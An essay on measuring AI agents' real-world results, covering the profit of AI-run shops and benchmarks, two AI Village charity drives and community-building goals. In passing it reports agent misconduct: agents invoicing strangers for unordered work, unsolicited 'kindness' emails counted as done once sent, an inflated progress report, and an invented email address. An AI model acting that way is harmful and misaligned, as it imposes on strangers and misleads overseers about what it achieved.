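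By late summer the figures seemed to conflict again. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing the New York Times, reported that Luna was "down $62,000" after four months. But etailment (2026) reported that just over $60,000 was left after about five months. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), an SFGate reporter saw the same fall, from $100,000 to $60,000, on monitors inside the store.

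A cash loss of $62,000 would have left $38,000 in the fourth month. To reach the next month's balance of just over $60,000, the store would have had to gain about $22,000 in a month, but its total revenue over five months was only around $20,000. Unless somebody added money, $62,000 was not the cash loss. It was most likely the remaining balance, mistaken for a loss, which would fit the small drop to just over $60,000 a month later. The figure might instead combine the cash loss with the cost of model usage, which was about $20,000 over five months. Those two do total around $60,000 after five months, but both should have been smaller after four.

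The cash loss after five months was therefore just under $40,000. The table adds two other costs.

| Cost boundary | Calculation | Result after about five months |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the store's account paid | 60,000 − 100,000 | −$40,000 |
| Model usage added | −40,000 − 20,000 | −$60,000 |
| Rent added, if Andon Labs paid it separately | −60,000 − (5 × 7,500) | −$97,500 |

The published figures don't show whether the account covered the rent. The balance fell by $40,000 despite $20,000 in revenue, so total spending must have been about $60,000. At least $15,000 of that went on stock. Five months' rent would have taken another $37,500, leaving $7,500 for everything else. Two full-time employees at an assumed $20 an hour would cost almost that much every month, so the account cannot have covered both the rent and the wages in full. Adding whichever it did not cover brings the full-cost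 loss to roughly $95,000 or more, before any allowance for unsold stock.

Luna's estimate of the store's break-even point, about $500 a day according to bzh.life, also depends on which costs are counted. If the figure means sales, and half of each sale is left after paying for the goods, $500 covers only the $250 daily rent. Adding one employee for eight hours at $20 an hour ($160 a day) and model usage (about $133 a day) would raise the break-even point to nearly $1,090. Luna told Sherwood News that the margin on sales had to cover rent and operating costs. Actual sales averaged about $133 a day, so the store was far from profitable even by that standard.

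Which costs to count depends on the question. An owner who wants to know whether an AI-run shop can support itself should count all of them, including supervision. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes staff manually checking almost every customer interaction with its vending machines, and a business that needs such checks has to pay for them. A researcher who wants to measure skill at shopkeeping can reasonably leave out the rent, because Luna did not choose the lease. Model usage is harder to exclude, because its cost depends partly on how long the agent thinks about each order.

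Model usage made up most of the losses that Bottleneck Labs reported. In its first experiment, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol had 24 hours, $350 and a working iPhone app with 61 users. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports a loss of $447, but the cash balance fell by only $99.50, to $250.50, which equals the price of a campaign of paid app testers that the agent bought. The other $347.50 is presumably model usage, since the run consumed 320.7 million input tokens. The agent's assigned goal was to grow the business rather than make a profit, and it gained five users and no revenue.

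Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that in the company's later 72-hour runs, the seven agents' combined cash fell from $2,100.00 to $1,740.20, a loss of $359.80, and model usage cost around $2,800 more. The only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself, which an evaluator should exclude because it merely moved the experimenters' money. The choice of when to count a sale mattered even more, because two agents sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work nobody had ordered. Counting those invoices as revenue when they were sent would have shown a profit of about $9,300 after model costs.

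An agent that did nothing would have kept its $300, while the seven agents finished with an average of $248.60. Evaluators should include this idle baseline in any comparison, because the agent with the smallest loss may simply have been the least active. Almost every agent in this experiment chose to sleep most of the time, one for more than 40 hours without a break.

### Simulated businesses

Researchers can restart a simulation from the same position to measure how much results vary, but they cannot reopen Andon Market on the same street with the same customers and a different agent.

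In Vending-Bench, the agent orders goods by email, sets prices, has a helper program fill the vending machine, and pays a fee of $2 a day. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, for up to 2,000 messages per run. One person with no prior knowledge of the task also tried it for five hours.

| Manager | Mean net worth | Worst run | Runs that gained money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 3 of 5 |
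| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 4 of 5 |
| One person | $844.05 | $844.05 | 1 of 1 |

The human result is a useful reference point but a weak estimate of what people can do. Someone with retail experience might have done far better, and a second novice might have failed.

Vending-Bench 2 added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, all problems Andon Labs had had with its real vending machines. Agents again start with $500. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average closing balance of $15,514.70 (±$1,074) over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87 (±$2,094) and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,936.76 (±$1,181). The ± figures are the spreads given by Andon Labs.

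The $245 between the two Claude models is tiny beside those spreads, so their order could easily change with another five runs. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is about $4,333. If the spreads are standard deviations of single runs, the standard error of that difference is:

√(1,074² + 2,094²) ÷ √5 ≈ $1,052

The lead is then about four standard errors, so luck is unlikely to explain it. If the spreads are already standard errors of the averages, the lead is only 1.8 standard errors, which is much weaker evidence. Anyone publishing scores should always specify which kind of spread they give.

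Even the leader is far from the limit. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year.

The choice of which costs to count affects simulated scores as well. The instructions to the agents mention a charge of $100 per million output tokens, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary. Andon Labs says a run typically produces 60 to 100 million output tokens. If the simulation deducts the charge for every token, the total is $6,000 to $10,000 a run, about as much as most of the leading models have left at the end. Two agents that run the business equally well could then finish thousands of dollars apart because one wrote more.

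An agent's profit in a simulation also depends on the simulation's rules, which may differ from a real market's. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) object in *CEO-Bench* that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench and can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. Their benchmark uses explicit formulas for almost everything. The agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash left at the end. The simulation ends in bankruptcy if cash drops below zero.

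Each day, the cash balance changes by the income from subscriptions and advertising minus spending on computing, support, development, marketing and research. The task is difficult because decisions have delayed effects and the agent lacks some relevant information. For example, poor support saves money today but loses customers later, and the agent never sees customer satisfaction directly.

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more than the initial $1 million, and none of them matched a simple program that follows fixed rules and uses no language model. If an agent makes a profit but earns less than that program, the result shows that the market was profitable but doesn't show that the agent's judgment added anything.

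The final balance also doesn't show whether a business still has customers. Claude Opus 4.8 built a larger customer base than Fable 5 but lost all its customers partway through, while Fable 5 kept a smaller base throughout. A buyer would pay much more for a company with subscribers than for one with the same cash and none, but both would get the same score. Reporting the last month's income beside the final balance would show the difference.

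### What profit mixes together

Profit depends on more than an agent's skill. *AutoVend (2026)*, a benchmark for fleets of vending machines, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Between the two phases of Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, the tools, the instructions and the number of locations, and its employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for bargains. These changes overlapped, so nobody can tell how much of the improved margin came from the newer models.

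Demand limits what any shopkeeper can earn. The agent Claudius made a mistake by offering Coke Zero for $3 beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free. But even an excellent manager would have had trouble earning much from a small fridge in an office with free drinks. Profit also omits the sales an agent never made. When a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it didn't take the offer. Its accounts don't include the profit of up to $85 that it missed.

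Novelty brings in customers who would not visit an ordinary shop. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that some people went out of their way to see Andon Market after hearing about the experiment. Thirteen days after the opening, a post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, said that revenue was growing but that novelty brings people in only once.

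Without the two special deals, the café took in about $242 a day in its first two weeks. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's model usage cost at least as much as the café took in. If a sale averages $8, nine sales bring in $72. Novelty may not explain the whole drop, since the weather and Mona's decisions may also have contributed. Still, the May figures were a poor guide to a normal week, and an evaluator of a real shop would do well to report the opening month separately.

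Human staff also affect the result, and not always toward profit. Axios quotes an attendant at Andon Market who said, "We're not pushing sales", while Slashdot relays a clerk's remark that it was "almost like I'm running the store". Andon Labs describes neither the store nor the café as a commercial venture. A profit or loss at either one therefore depends partly on how the people around the agent chose to run an experiment.

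Starting capital determines how many mistakes an agent can survive. Luna could lose $40,000 and carry on, whereas an agent with $300 would have been out of business within days. Dividing by the capital helps a little:

return on capital = profit ÷ starting capital

By this measure, the cash loss was 40% at Andon Market and 17% in the seven Bottleneck runs. These losses are hard to compare because the first took five months and the second three days. High returns are also easier to earn on small sums when demand is limited. GPT-6 Astra multiplied its $500 by 31 in Vending-Bench 2, but it would not have turned $50,000 into $1.5 million with one vending machine.

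*E-Commerce Bench (2026)*, a simulation of online shops, shows how payment delays can ruin an agent with a workable plan. Revenue from a sale stays in escrow for nine days, followed by another wait to withdraw it. Two runs with GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had reached them. In the benchmark, a large cash buffer helps an agent survive but limits its growth, because the agent can't spend that money on stock. A cautious agent may therefore earn a very different profit from a bold one of equal skill.

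Luck is the only influence on profit that repeated runs can measure. Chen and colleagues give each part of their simulation its own stream of random numbers, so with the same seed, changing a decision in one part does not change chance events in the others. This makes it easier to compare what two agents did under the same conditions. A real shop's run cannot be repeated, and a single viral post or a week of rain can affect its profit more than months of good or bad pricing.

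### Mean, median, worst run or bankruptcy rate

The mean is the right summary for someone who will run many copies of an agent and pool the money, because large gains in a few runs offset losses in the others. Someone who will run the agent only once can't rely on this averaging. Suppose five runs end with $400, $450, $500, $550 and $8,100. The mean is $2,000, but four of the five runs end below $600, so the median, $500, is a much better forecast of a single run.

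In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean net worth was more than twice o3-mini's, but o3-mini made money in four runs out of five and Sonnet in only three. An investor with a hundred machines should have preferred Sonnet, though the choice is less clear for a person with one machine who mainly wants to avoid a loss.

Vending-Bench 2 also offers the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n results. For balances of $100 and $10,000 it is $1,000, whereas the ordinary mean is $5,050. The geometric mean therefore penalises uneven results, and it suits an owner who reinvests everything from one period in the next. However, a single balance of zero makes it zero, and it has no useful meaning for negative balances.

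A model's best run is its least trustworthy result because, as with pass@k, extra attempts alone make a success more likely. Chen and colleagues chart each model's best run but also publish all three runs, which show that even the strongest models don't consistently make a profit.

The worst run is informative when one bad outcome would do lasting damage, such as the loss of savings that the owner cannot replace. Comparing worst runs is fair only between agents with the same number of runs, because more runs give more chances of a disaster. If each run has a 10% chance of going terribly, an agent has a 41% chance of at least one terrible run in five. Backlund and Petersson caution against reading much into the human baseline's first place in the worst-run ranking, because the human baseline had only one run and each model had five.

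A bankruptcy rate is an even better measure when going broke ends the business, but it depends on how the benchmark defines bankruptcy. CEO-Bench ends a run the first time cash goes below zero. E-Commerce Bench ends it only after ten overdrawn mornings in a row, so one run with Claude Opus 4.6 survived fifteen scattered overdrafts. Of the 90 runs in E-Commerce Bench, ten (11%) went bankrupt under this rule, and 17 (19%) would have if the first overdraft had counted. On 66 of the 177 overdrawn days, the agent had enough money in another account to cover the shortfall, so the stricter rule would have penalized some agents for failing to make a transfer.

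Bankruptcies are also too rare to measure well in a handful of runs. An agent that fails 30% of the time will get through five runs without a single bankruptcy in about one case out of six. *E-Commerce Bench* therefore adds a measure of how close each agent came:

drawdown = largest fall in money ÷ peak total assets

Drawdown is divided by the peak because successful agents have more to lose. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest fall in yuan, but it also earned the most. Five models had drawdowns of more than half their peak, including all four that ever went bankrupt. Drawdown can be calculated from a single run, so it is one of the few measures of financial risk that can also be used for a real shop.

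## Money raised for charity

The total raised by a charity appeal is exact, which a shop's profit rarely is, because the donation platform records every gift and there is no unsold stock to value. But the total includes gifts from people who would have given anyway, and it excludes the appeal's costs. The AI Village team set the same fundraising goal twice, a year apart, and the newer, much more capable agents raised about a quarter as much money as the earlier ones.

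### The 2025 drive

In April 2025 the team told four agents to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. At first the agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o. They chose Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A supplements to children, and set up a page on the donation site JustGiving. Supporters in the EU could not give through that page, so the agents added another for the Malaria Consortium.

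The drive lasted 38 calendar days, during which each agent worked about 60 hours, all on weekdays. The agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The total of $1,984 was 28.3% of their $7,000 target. JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* puts the second sum at $502.26, within a dollar of the agents' own figure. The agents' last-day appeal, *FINAL HOURS*, already gives the total as $1,984, which suggests that the appeal brought in nothing.

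Four agents working 60 hours each makes 240 agent-hours:

1,984 ÷ 240 ≈ $8.27 per agent-hour

This rate counts every agent equally. The AI Village team reports that GPT-4o kept pausing itself until they replaced it on the twelfth day, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the money. If Sonnet could have raised the same sum alone, the rate would have been $33.

The group chat was still open to viewers during this drive. Binksmith, one of the organisers, recalls in his guide *How the AI Village works* that viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. One person had to tell Sonnet that it had made up the address it was trying to send a thank-you email to. Others asked for a game of Wordle, a four-day itinerary for Warsaw and maths exercises in Spanish. The agents therefore raised the $1,984 while viewers were both helping and distracting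 them, and nobody knows which had the larger effect.

### The 2026 drive

The team set the goal again on 2 April 2026, the project's first anniversary. To make the comparison fairer, it limited the drive to four of its most capable agents: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joined in the last days. Gemini 3.1 Pro's post *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders* credits twelve agents, but the team's opening message had told all other agents not to take part.

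The agents chose Doctors Without Borders after the team advised them to pick a widely known charity. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports that they raised $510 from 17 donors. The donation page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), lists $505 of that, against a target of $5,000. The other $5 may have come through the charity's own site, which the agents also linked to.

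The agents wrongly believed that the 2025 drive had raised only $232, a figure they had seen on a page belonging to one of the earlier agents. When Binksmith corrected them on the thirteenth day, they had raised $300 and were celebrating a new record, but that was only 15% of the actual 2025 total. They published a correction and set a new target of more than $2,000. An evaluator relying on their progress reports just before the correction would have recorded a success.

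The agents produced a lot of promotion, but most of it went to other AIs, which were unlikely to donate. They built a 29-page campaign site, made two videos and two games, and wrote a poem to be unlocked at $500. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for AI agents, Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

### Why the total fell

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1,984 | $510 |
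| Agents at one time | 4 | 4, then 6 |
| Hours per agent over the whole drive | About 60 | About 68 |
| Raised per agent-hour | $8.27 | About $1.70 |
| Donors | At most 26 | 17 |
| Average gift | At least $76 | $30 |
| Viewers in the chat | Yes | No |
| Staff approval for unsolicited outreach | Not required | Required |

The 2026 total is nearly 300 agent-hours if the agents worked four hours on each of 17 weekdays. AI Digest lists only 93 hours, which would raise the 2026 rate to about $5.50 an hour, still below the earlier rate. But 93 is close to four hours for each of the drive's 23 calendar days, so it probably measures how long the Village was open rather than the agents' combined working hours.

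The 2025 pages had 17 and 9 supporters, so at most 26 people gave, and fewer if some gave to both. The number of donors fell by no more than about a third, while the average gift fell by at least 60%. Most of the drop in money raised therefore came from smaller gifts. A few large gifts from viewers in 2025 could explain the difference on their own.

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the fall in donations mainly to the audience. People watching the agents were the main source of donations in 2025, but they were less excited in 2026. They could no longer talk to the agents in the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer new. She rejects the idea that the 2025 models were better fundraisers.

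Her explanation fits the evidence, though the restriction on outreach may also have mattered. The agents needed permission before contacting people who had not approached them. gemini-3-1-pro's *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026) describes the agent waiting for decisions on requests to post on Reddit, GitHub and a forum. A bug also lost the requests made on the day the team introduced its approval tool. The rule protected strangers from spam but also closed off many ways a more capable agent could have found new donors. The models, audience, charity and rules all changed together, so the two totals can't show how much any one of them contributed.

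### Gross receipts and costs

Gross receipts are the gifts that reached the charity during a fixed period, minus refunds. An evaluator should take them from the platform's records and exclude pledges, gifts from the experimenters, and any matching money a sponsor had already committed.

Net receipts subtract the cost of raising the money. The charities paid JustGiving a small fee in 2025, but the agents' running costs were far larger. *My pitch for the AI Village*, an essay by one of the project's donors, estimates that running four agents continuously would cost $400,000 a year. That is about $46 an hour, or $2,740 for the 60 hours of the 2025 drive. On this estimate, the drive lost about $750 before counting staff time.

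The loss was probably greater in 2026. Binksmith estimated that the Village's computing and infrastructure cost around $10,000 a month in June 2026, when it had more than 15 agents. If every agent cost the same, the fundraising group's share for its 17 working days would have been roughly $2,000, about four times what it raised.

Staff costs are harder to assign to the fundraising because AI Digest's budget also covered other projects. In its funding appeal, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, the team of three asked for $0.8 million to continue its work for a year from May 2025. Even 1% of that would be $8,000, four times the total raised for charity in 2025.

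Whether to subtract these costs depends on what the amount raised is meant to show. The organisers ran the Village to learn about agents, and the charities did not pay for it, so Helen Keller International was not $750 worse off. But someone who proposes to use agents as fundraisers has to count the cost of running them.

### Who gave, and who gave again

The number of distinct donors shows whether an appeal depended on one rich supporter. Counting them requires matching names or payment details, because one person can give several times or through several pages. An agent given this number as a target could easily inflate it by asking a hundred people for a dollar each.

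The number of donors with no earlier connection to the project is a more useful measure of whether an agent can find support. The evaluator could exclude staff, newsletter subscribers and people who had already spoken to the agents, and give each promotional channel its own link to the donation page. A short question at checkout about how the donor heard of the appeal would account for donors who didn't use those links.

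Neither drive has a published count of this kind, but all five visible messages on the 2026 donation page praise or thank the agents or the experiment, and only two also mention the merits of the charity. One message came from another instance of Claude and the person who runs it, who had met the Village agents during an earlier goal. These donors seem to have been supporting the agents as much as the medical work.

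A donor with a prior connection to the agent would not necessarily have given anyway. A regular viewer might give to charity for the first time because the agent asked, while a stranger who finds the page by searching for Doctors Without Borders may already have been about to donate. The agent's effect on giving therefore has to be estimated separately from the count of newcomers, which measures its reach.

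Repeat giving shows whether the support lasts:

repeat rate = donors who give again within a year ÷ all donors to the drive

The 2026 drive was a chance to measure how many of the 2025 donors gave again, but Tekofsky does not report the figure. A low rate would be unsurprising. Sonnet wanted to thank donors because thanks are supposed to encourage further gifts, but it had no addresses for them. In 2026 a supporter complained that the agents' thank-you generator felt "kinda like your lying", because its messages were neither personal nor written by the agents.

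Giving What We Can's experience suggests waiting for several years of data before estimating a new donor's value. The charity, which encourages people to pledge 10% of their income, found that only about 30% of its pledgers were still recording donations on its platform after five years. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) reports that those who continued gave about as much as before, but average giving fell as others stopped. The previous evaluation had found average giving stable or rising. People who gave once to celebrate an AI project's birthday have made no pledge, so their later giving could well fall faster.

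### Money that would not otherwise have been given

Counterfactual money is the part of the total that donors gave because of the appeal. On a strict definition, it includes only gifts they would not otherwise have made to any charity. If someone gives Helen Keller International $50 they had planned to give to a museum, the charity gains $50 but total giving stays the same.

Some evaluators use a looser definition. Whitfield (2025), in *Impact evaluation toolkit for giving multiplier organisations v0.1*, a guide for groups that spend money on persuading others to give, also counts gifts that would have gone to a less effective charity. Its calculation has four parts:

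money caused = recorded gifts × recording adjustment × share caused × effectiveness adjustment

The recording adjustment corrects for missing or overstated gifts, and is 100% when every gift passes through the platform. The effectiveness adjustment compares the charities that received the money with a highly cost-effective one. The share caused is usually the hardest to estimate. Whitfield lists best guesses of 26% to 50% from earlier evaluations, and 17% to 20% on sceptical assumptions.

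If those best guesses apply to the Village's 2025 drive, the agents caused between $516 and $992 of the $1,984 raised, much less than the $2,740 it cost to run them. The guesses may not apply, because the evaluations covered organisations whose donors often give regularly. Some of the Village's viewers may have been regular donors too, but others may have given only because the situation amused them.

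Donor surveys are the usual way to estimate the share of donations that an appeal caused. An organisation asks donors, at checkout or later, what they would have done without the appeal. Their answers are guesses, and the wording of the question affects them. Whitfield recommends sending several short surveys with different wordings to different donors. Neutral wording helps reduce social-desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that seems most welcome. This bias probably inflates the estimate for AI agents, since a donor who has just called the agents "precious" may be reluctant to tell them that they made no difference.

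Non-response is another problem, because people who ignore the survey may have cared less about the appeal. Whitfield suggests following up with a sample of them and weighting their answers to represent everyone who didn't respond.

The survey should also weight each donor's answer by the size of their gift. Suppose 15 people give $40 each and one gives $1,400, for a total of $2,000. Twelve of the small donors say they gave only because of the agent, while the large donor had already planned the gift. Counting donors equally would attribute 75% of the money, or $1,500, to the agent, but those twelve donors gave only $480, or 24%. Some organisations that Whitfield draws on have found that large donors are less likely to credit the organisation for their gift.

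**Randomised appeals** can measure how much an agent's appeal increases donations without asking donors what they would have given otherwise. Suppose a charity has 1,000 past supporters and lets the agent write to a random half of them. The 500 who receive the appeal give $1,500 over the next month, and the other 500 give $900. The appeal caused about $600 of the donations, or 40% of what the first group gave.

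Chance is a serious problem because a few people often give most of the money, so one $600 gift could create or erase the whole difference. The comparison can also understate the appeal's effect if the second group hears about the appeal from friends. It overstates the effect if people in the first group give less to other charities or give in June what they had planned to give in December, and the charity's own records show neither change.

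If random assignment is impossible, the evaluator can compare donors with people who have a similar giving history but never saw the appeal. But people who follow AI experiments probably differ from their matches in ways that donation records don't cover. Comparing a charity's income before and during the drive would not help either, because $510 would be too small to distinguish from normal variation at an organisation as large as Doctors Without Borders.

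In a randomised experiment reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants could donate from a £1 bonus after a text conversation with either an AI or a professional canvasser from a British fundraising firm. The AI increased the share of the bonus donated by 14.7 percentage points more than the canvassers did (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). This is strong evidence that AI can persuade people who are already in a conversation with it. However, the Village agents first had to find people to talk to, and the experiment's participants were donating from a bonus rather than from money they had planned to spend.

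Surveys of opinion cannot replace such tests, because an agent that makes people feel warmly about a charity may still raise little money for it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured how conversations with AI affected attitudes and actions, such as signing petitions and donating, among 14,779 people. The conversations changed both, but the researchers found no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour.

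### When the survey decides the sign

Suppose an agent raises $2,000 at a cost of $900. Donors say that they would have given 60% of the money anyway. The net counterfactual result is:

2,000 × (1 − 0.60) − 900 = −$100

The drive raised $2,000 in total and $1,100 net, but it cost more than it added to charity. Different survey answers would change this assessment considerably.

| Share donors would have given anyway | Money caused | Result after $900 in costs |
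|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1,200 | +$300 |
| 50% | $1,000 | +$100 |
| 55% | $900 | $0 |
| 60% | $800 | −$100 |
| 80% | $400 | −$500 |

The result changes sign when 55% of the money would have been given anyway (1 − 900/2,000). A small survey cannot reliably distinguish 55% from 60%. If 20 donors gave $100 each and 12 of them say they would have given anyway, the 95% margin of error is about 21 percentage points. The result could be anywhere from about +$330 to −$530, even if every donor answered accurately.

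Large organisations face the same uncertainty. Whitfield's best guess was that Giving What We Can caused $6 of giving to highly effective charities for every dollar it spent in 2023 and 2024. With sceptical values for every assumption, the figure was $0.90, less than the dollar spent. He considers that combination very unlikely, because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. Whitfield had several surveys and a large donation database, but an evaluator of a single agent run will have much less data. The evaluator should publish the break-even share beside the survey result so readers can judge how close the two are.

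### When the plain total is enough

The total raised is worth reporting first because anyone can check it against the platform's record. People who disagree about what viewers would otherwise have done can still agree that $1,984 reached the charities. A counterfactual estimate is closer to what a funder wants to know, but an evaluator can inflate it by choosing a favourable survey question.

The total raised is enough to show that agents can raise money for charity. The 2025 drive showed that AI agents, with people helping in the chat, could set up a working appeal and collect nearly $2,000 from real donors. The 2026 drive showed that agents could still collect $510 when viewers could no longer join the chat. Neither total is enough to show that the agents were worth their cost, that they increased charitable giving by that amount, or that one generation of models was better at fundraising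 than another.

An evaluator can compare two agents by the total each raises, without surveying donors, if each agent writes to a random half of the same mailing list, spends the same amount, and follows the same rules about false claims. On average, the two halves would have given the same amount anyway, so the difference between the totals estimates how much more one agent added to donations than the other.

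## Community building and other goals that cannot simply be counted

People who join a group are less interchangeable than dollars given to a charity, because one person may befriend half the members while another signs up and never returns. Five goals in the AI Village ended in a count of people or messages, and none of the counts covers everything the agents had set out to do.

### What the counts from the AI Village show

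In May 2025 the Village agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. On 18 June, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a summary written by a language model, puts the number at about 25. The difference hardly matters against a target of 100, but at a smaller event it could matter whether helpers are counted.

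The headcount shows that the agents could, with help, bring people to a set place at a set time. Visitors to the chat taught them to paste a link correctly, and the organisers eventually told them to stop looking for a venue and choose a park. The headcount is weaker evidence that the agents could attract strangers. Larissa Schiavo, who works with an AI research organisation, volunteered the day before to read the story aloud. She recalls in *PRIMARY HOPE* that the audience was mostly people she knew and others interested in AI safety, so some may have come because of her, but one person said they had flown in from Texas.

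The agents followed up with a feedback survey and an encore picnic. The number of people who came to both gatherings would be better evidence of a community than the first gathering's attendance of 23, but AI Village's account doesn't include it.

In June 2026 the team had newer agents organise another event in San Francisco, with a $1,000 budget and a week of Schiavo's time. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reports more than 70 RSVPs and 15 attendees. Counting RSVPs would have overstated the turnout more than fourfold. The AI Digest newsletter also promoted the event, so the RSVPs were not entirely the agents' work. As with the two charity drives, the smaller turnout doesn't show that the newer agents were worse, because the venue, the kind of event and its novelty were all different.

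The newsletter goal told each agent to "establish an audience" and to join a scene by responding to other bloggers (AI Digest, *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere*, 2025). The count of 98 subscribers measures only the audience. To join a scene, the agents left comments about a faulty visitor counter on analytics blogs, and claimed to have reached 50 sites. That number measures how much they wrote, not whether any blogger welcomed it. Some readers discussed consciousness with the agents, and one of these readers wrote a memorial poem for two agents that were leaving the Village. These exchanges are better evidence, but a subscriber count doesn't capture them.

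For the experiment on how far people trust AI recommendations, the agents calculated that they needed 126 participants but recruited 39. The design was also flawed, though sources disagree about how. AI Village's review of 2025 says that the control condition was missing, while AI Village's *Research Robots* says that the experimental condition was. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* gives the fullest explanation. The survey asked for the last digit of each person's birth year, which the agents meant to use to assign people to 18 conditions, but they never set up the assignment, so there were no groups to compare. Even a working assignment would have left about two people in each condition. A measure of research ability would first have to establish whether the data could answer the research question.

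In December 2025 the organisers set a stricter rule for the kindness goal, under which an act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it (AI Digest, *Do random acts of kindness!*, 2025). By Christmas Day the agents had tallied 157 acts, mostly thank-you emails to software developers and educators, but had only one confirmed positive response. They had been checking only that each message was sent. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructs one case from the logs. Claude Opus 4.5 marked its email to Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, as complete when its Sent folder went from 58 to 59 messages. Pike was furious, and two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, also objected.

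The rule exposed the failure, but it would be hard to use as a precise measure. Most recipients never replied, and their silence could mean that they were mildly pleased, that they were irritated, or that the email had gone to spam. GPT-5.2 told at least one recipient that no reply was needed, which was considerate but made confirmation less likely. Following up to ask for confirmation would have made the emails even more annoying. On the last day the agents built a web form where people could ask for help. An evaluator could have counted the requests that requesters marked as fulfilled, without contacting anyone who had not asked for help.

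### What a community is and how to measure one

Members of a community have some tie to the group, whereas an audience can consist of people who have no contact with one another. The psychologists McMillan and Chavis proposed in 1986 that a sense of community has four elements: membership (members feel that they belong), influence (they affect the group and it affects them), fulfilment of needs (they expect the group to meet some of their needs), and emotional connection (they share experiences that matter to them). A newsletter might meet a reader's need for information without providing the other three.

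Suppose an agent spends three months building an online forum for amateur astronomers. The table gives five measures of the result, with invented figures.

| Indicator | Calculation | Result | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | People who joined | 200 | Members who never came back |
| Retention | People who posted in both months 1 and 2 ÷ people who posted in month 1 | 18 ÷ 40 = 45% | Regular readers who never post |
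| Contact | Replies from one member to another ÷ all replies | 180 ÷ 600 = 30% | Whether the replies are friendly |
| Members' reports | Average answer on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | The views of people who left |
| Survival | Members' weekly posts two months after the agent stops ÷ weekly posts before | 30 ÷ 120 = 25% | A few people writing nearly everything |

*Are All Successful Communities Alike?* (2019), a study of Reddit communities, measures success by growth, retention, survival and volume of activity. It counts growth over the year after a community reaches a certain number of users. Measuring an agent's community from, say, its 20th member instead of its first day would likewise make it easier to compare agents that start with an audience to those that start without one, although an existing audience may still help later.

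Activity is the easiest of these measures for an agent to inflate, because the agent can write posts itself. The evaluator should exclude the agent's posts from every count and check how much of the remaining conversation depends on the agent. In the astronomy forum, 70% of replies involve the agent. If 98 newsletter subscribers each wrote to the author but never to one another, none of the 4,753 possible pairs of subscribers (98 × 97 ÷ 2) would be connected, and no group would remain if the author left.

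Surveys can detect ties that don't show up in posts. In the Brief Sense of Community Scale, described in *Psychometric properties of the brief sense of community scale*, respondents rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with eight statements about their neighbourhood. The statements cover McMillan and Chavis's four elements of sense of community. *A Mixed‐Methods Investigation of the Role of Sense of Community* adapted the scale for an online memory course for older adults by replacing "neighbourhood" with "online community". It required an average above 3, the neutral point, to conclude that a sense of community existed.

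An average can pass that threshold while many members feel excluded. If five members answer 5 to every question and four answer 1, the average is 3.2. The evaluator should therefore also publish the spread of answers. People who left are unlikely to answer, so an agent could raise the average by driving away unhappy members. Surveying everyone who joined in the first month, including those who have since left, reduces this problem if enough of them respond.

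More specific questions can help explain a low score. *How Conversational Structure and Style Shape Online Community Experiences* (2025) asked Reddit users whether they recognise most participants' screen names, have friends in the community they can depend on, and feel they have influence over what the community is like. It also asked about harassment and whether members have a say in moderators' decisions. Members of a forum run by an agent could rate it highly for help but poorly for their own influence, particularly if the agent makes every decision within seconds.

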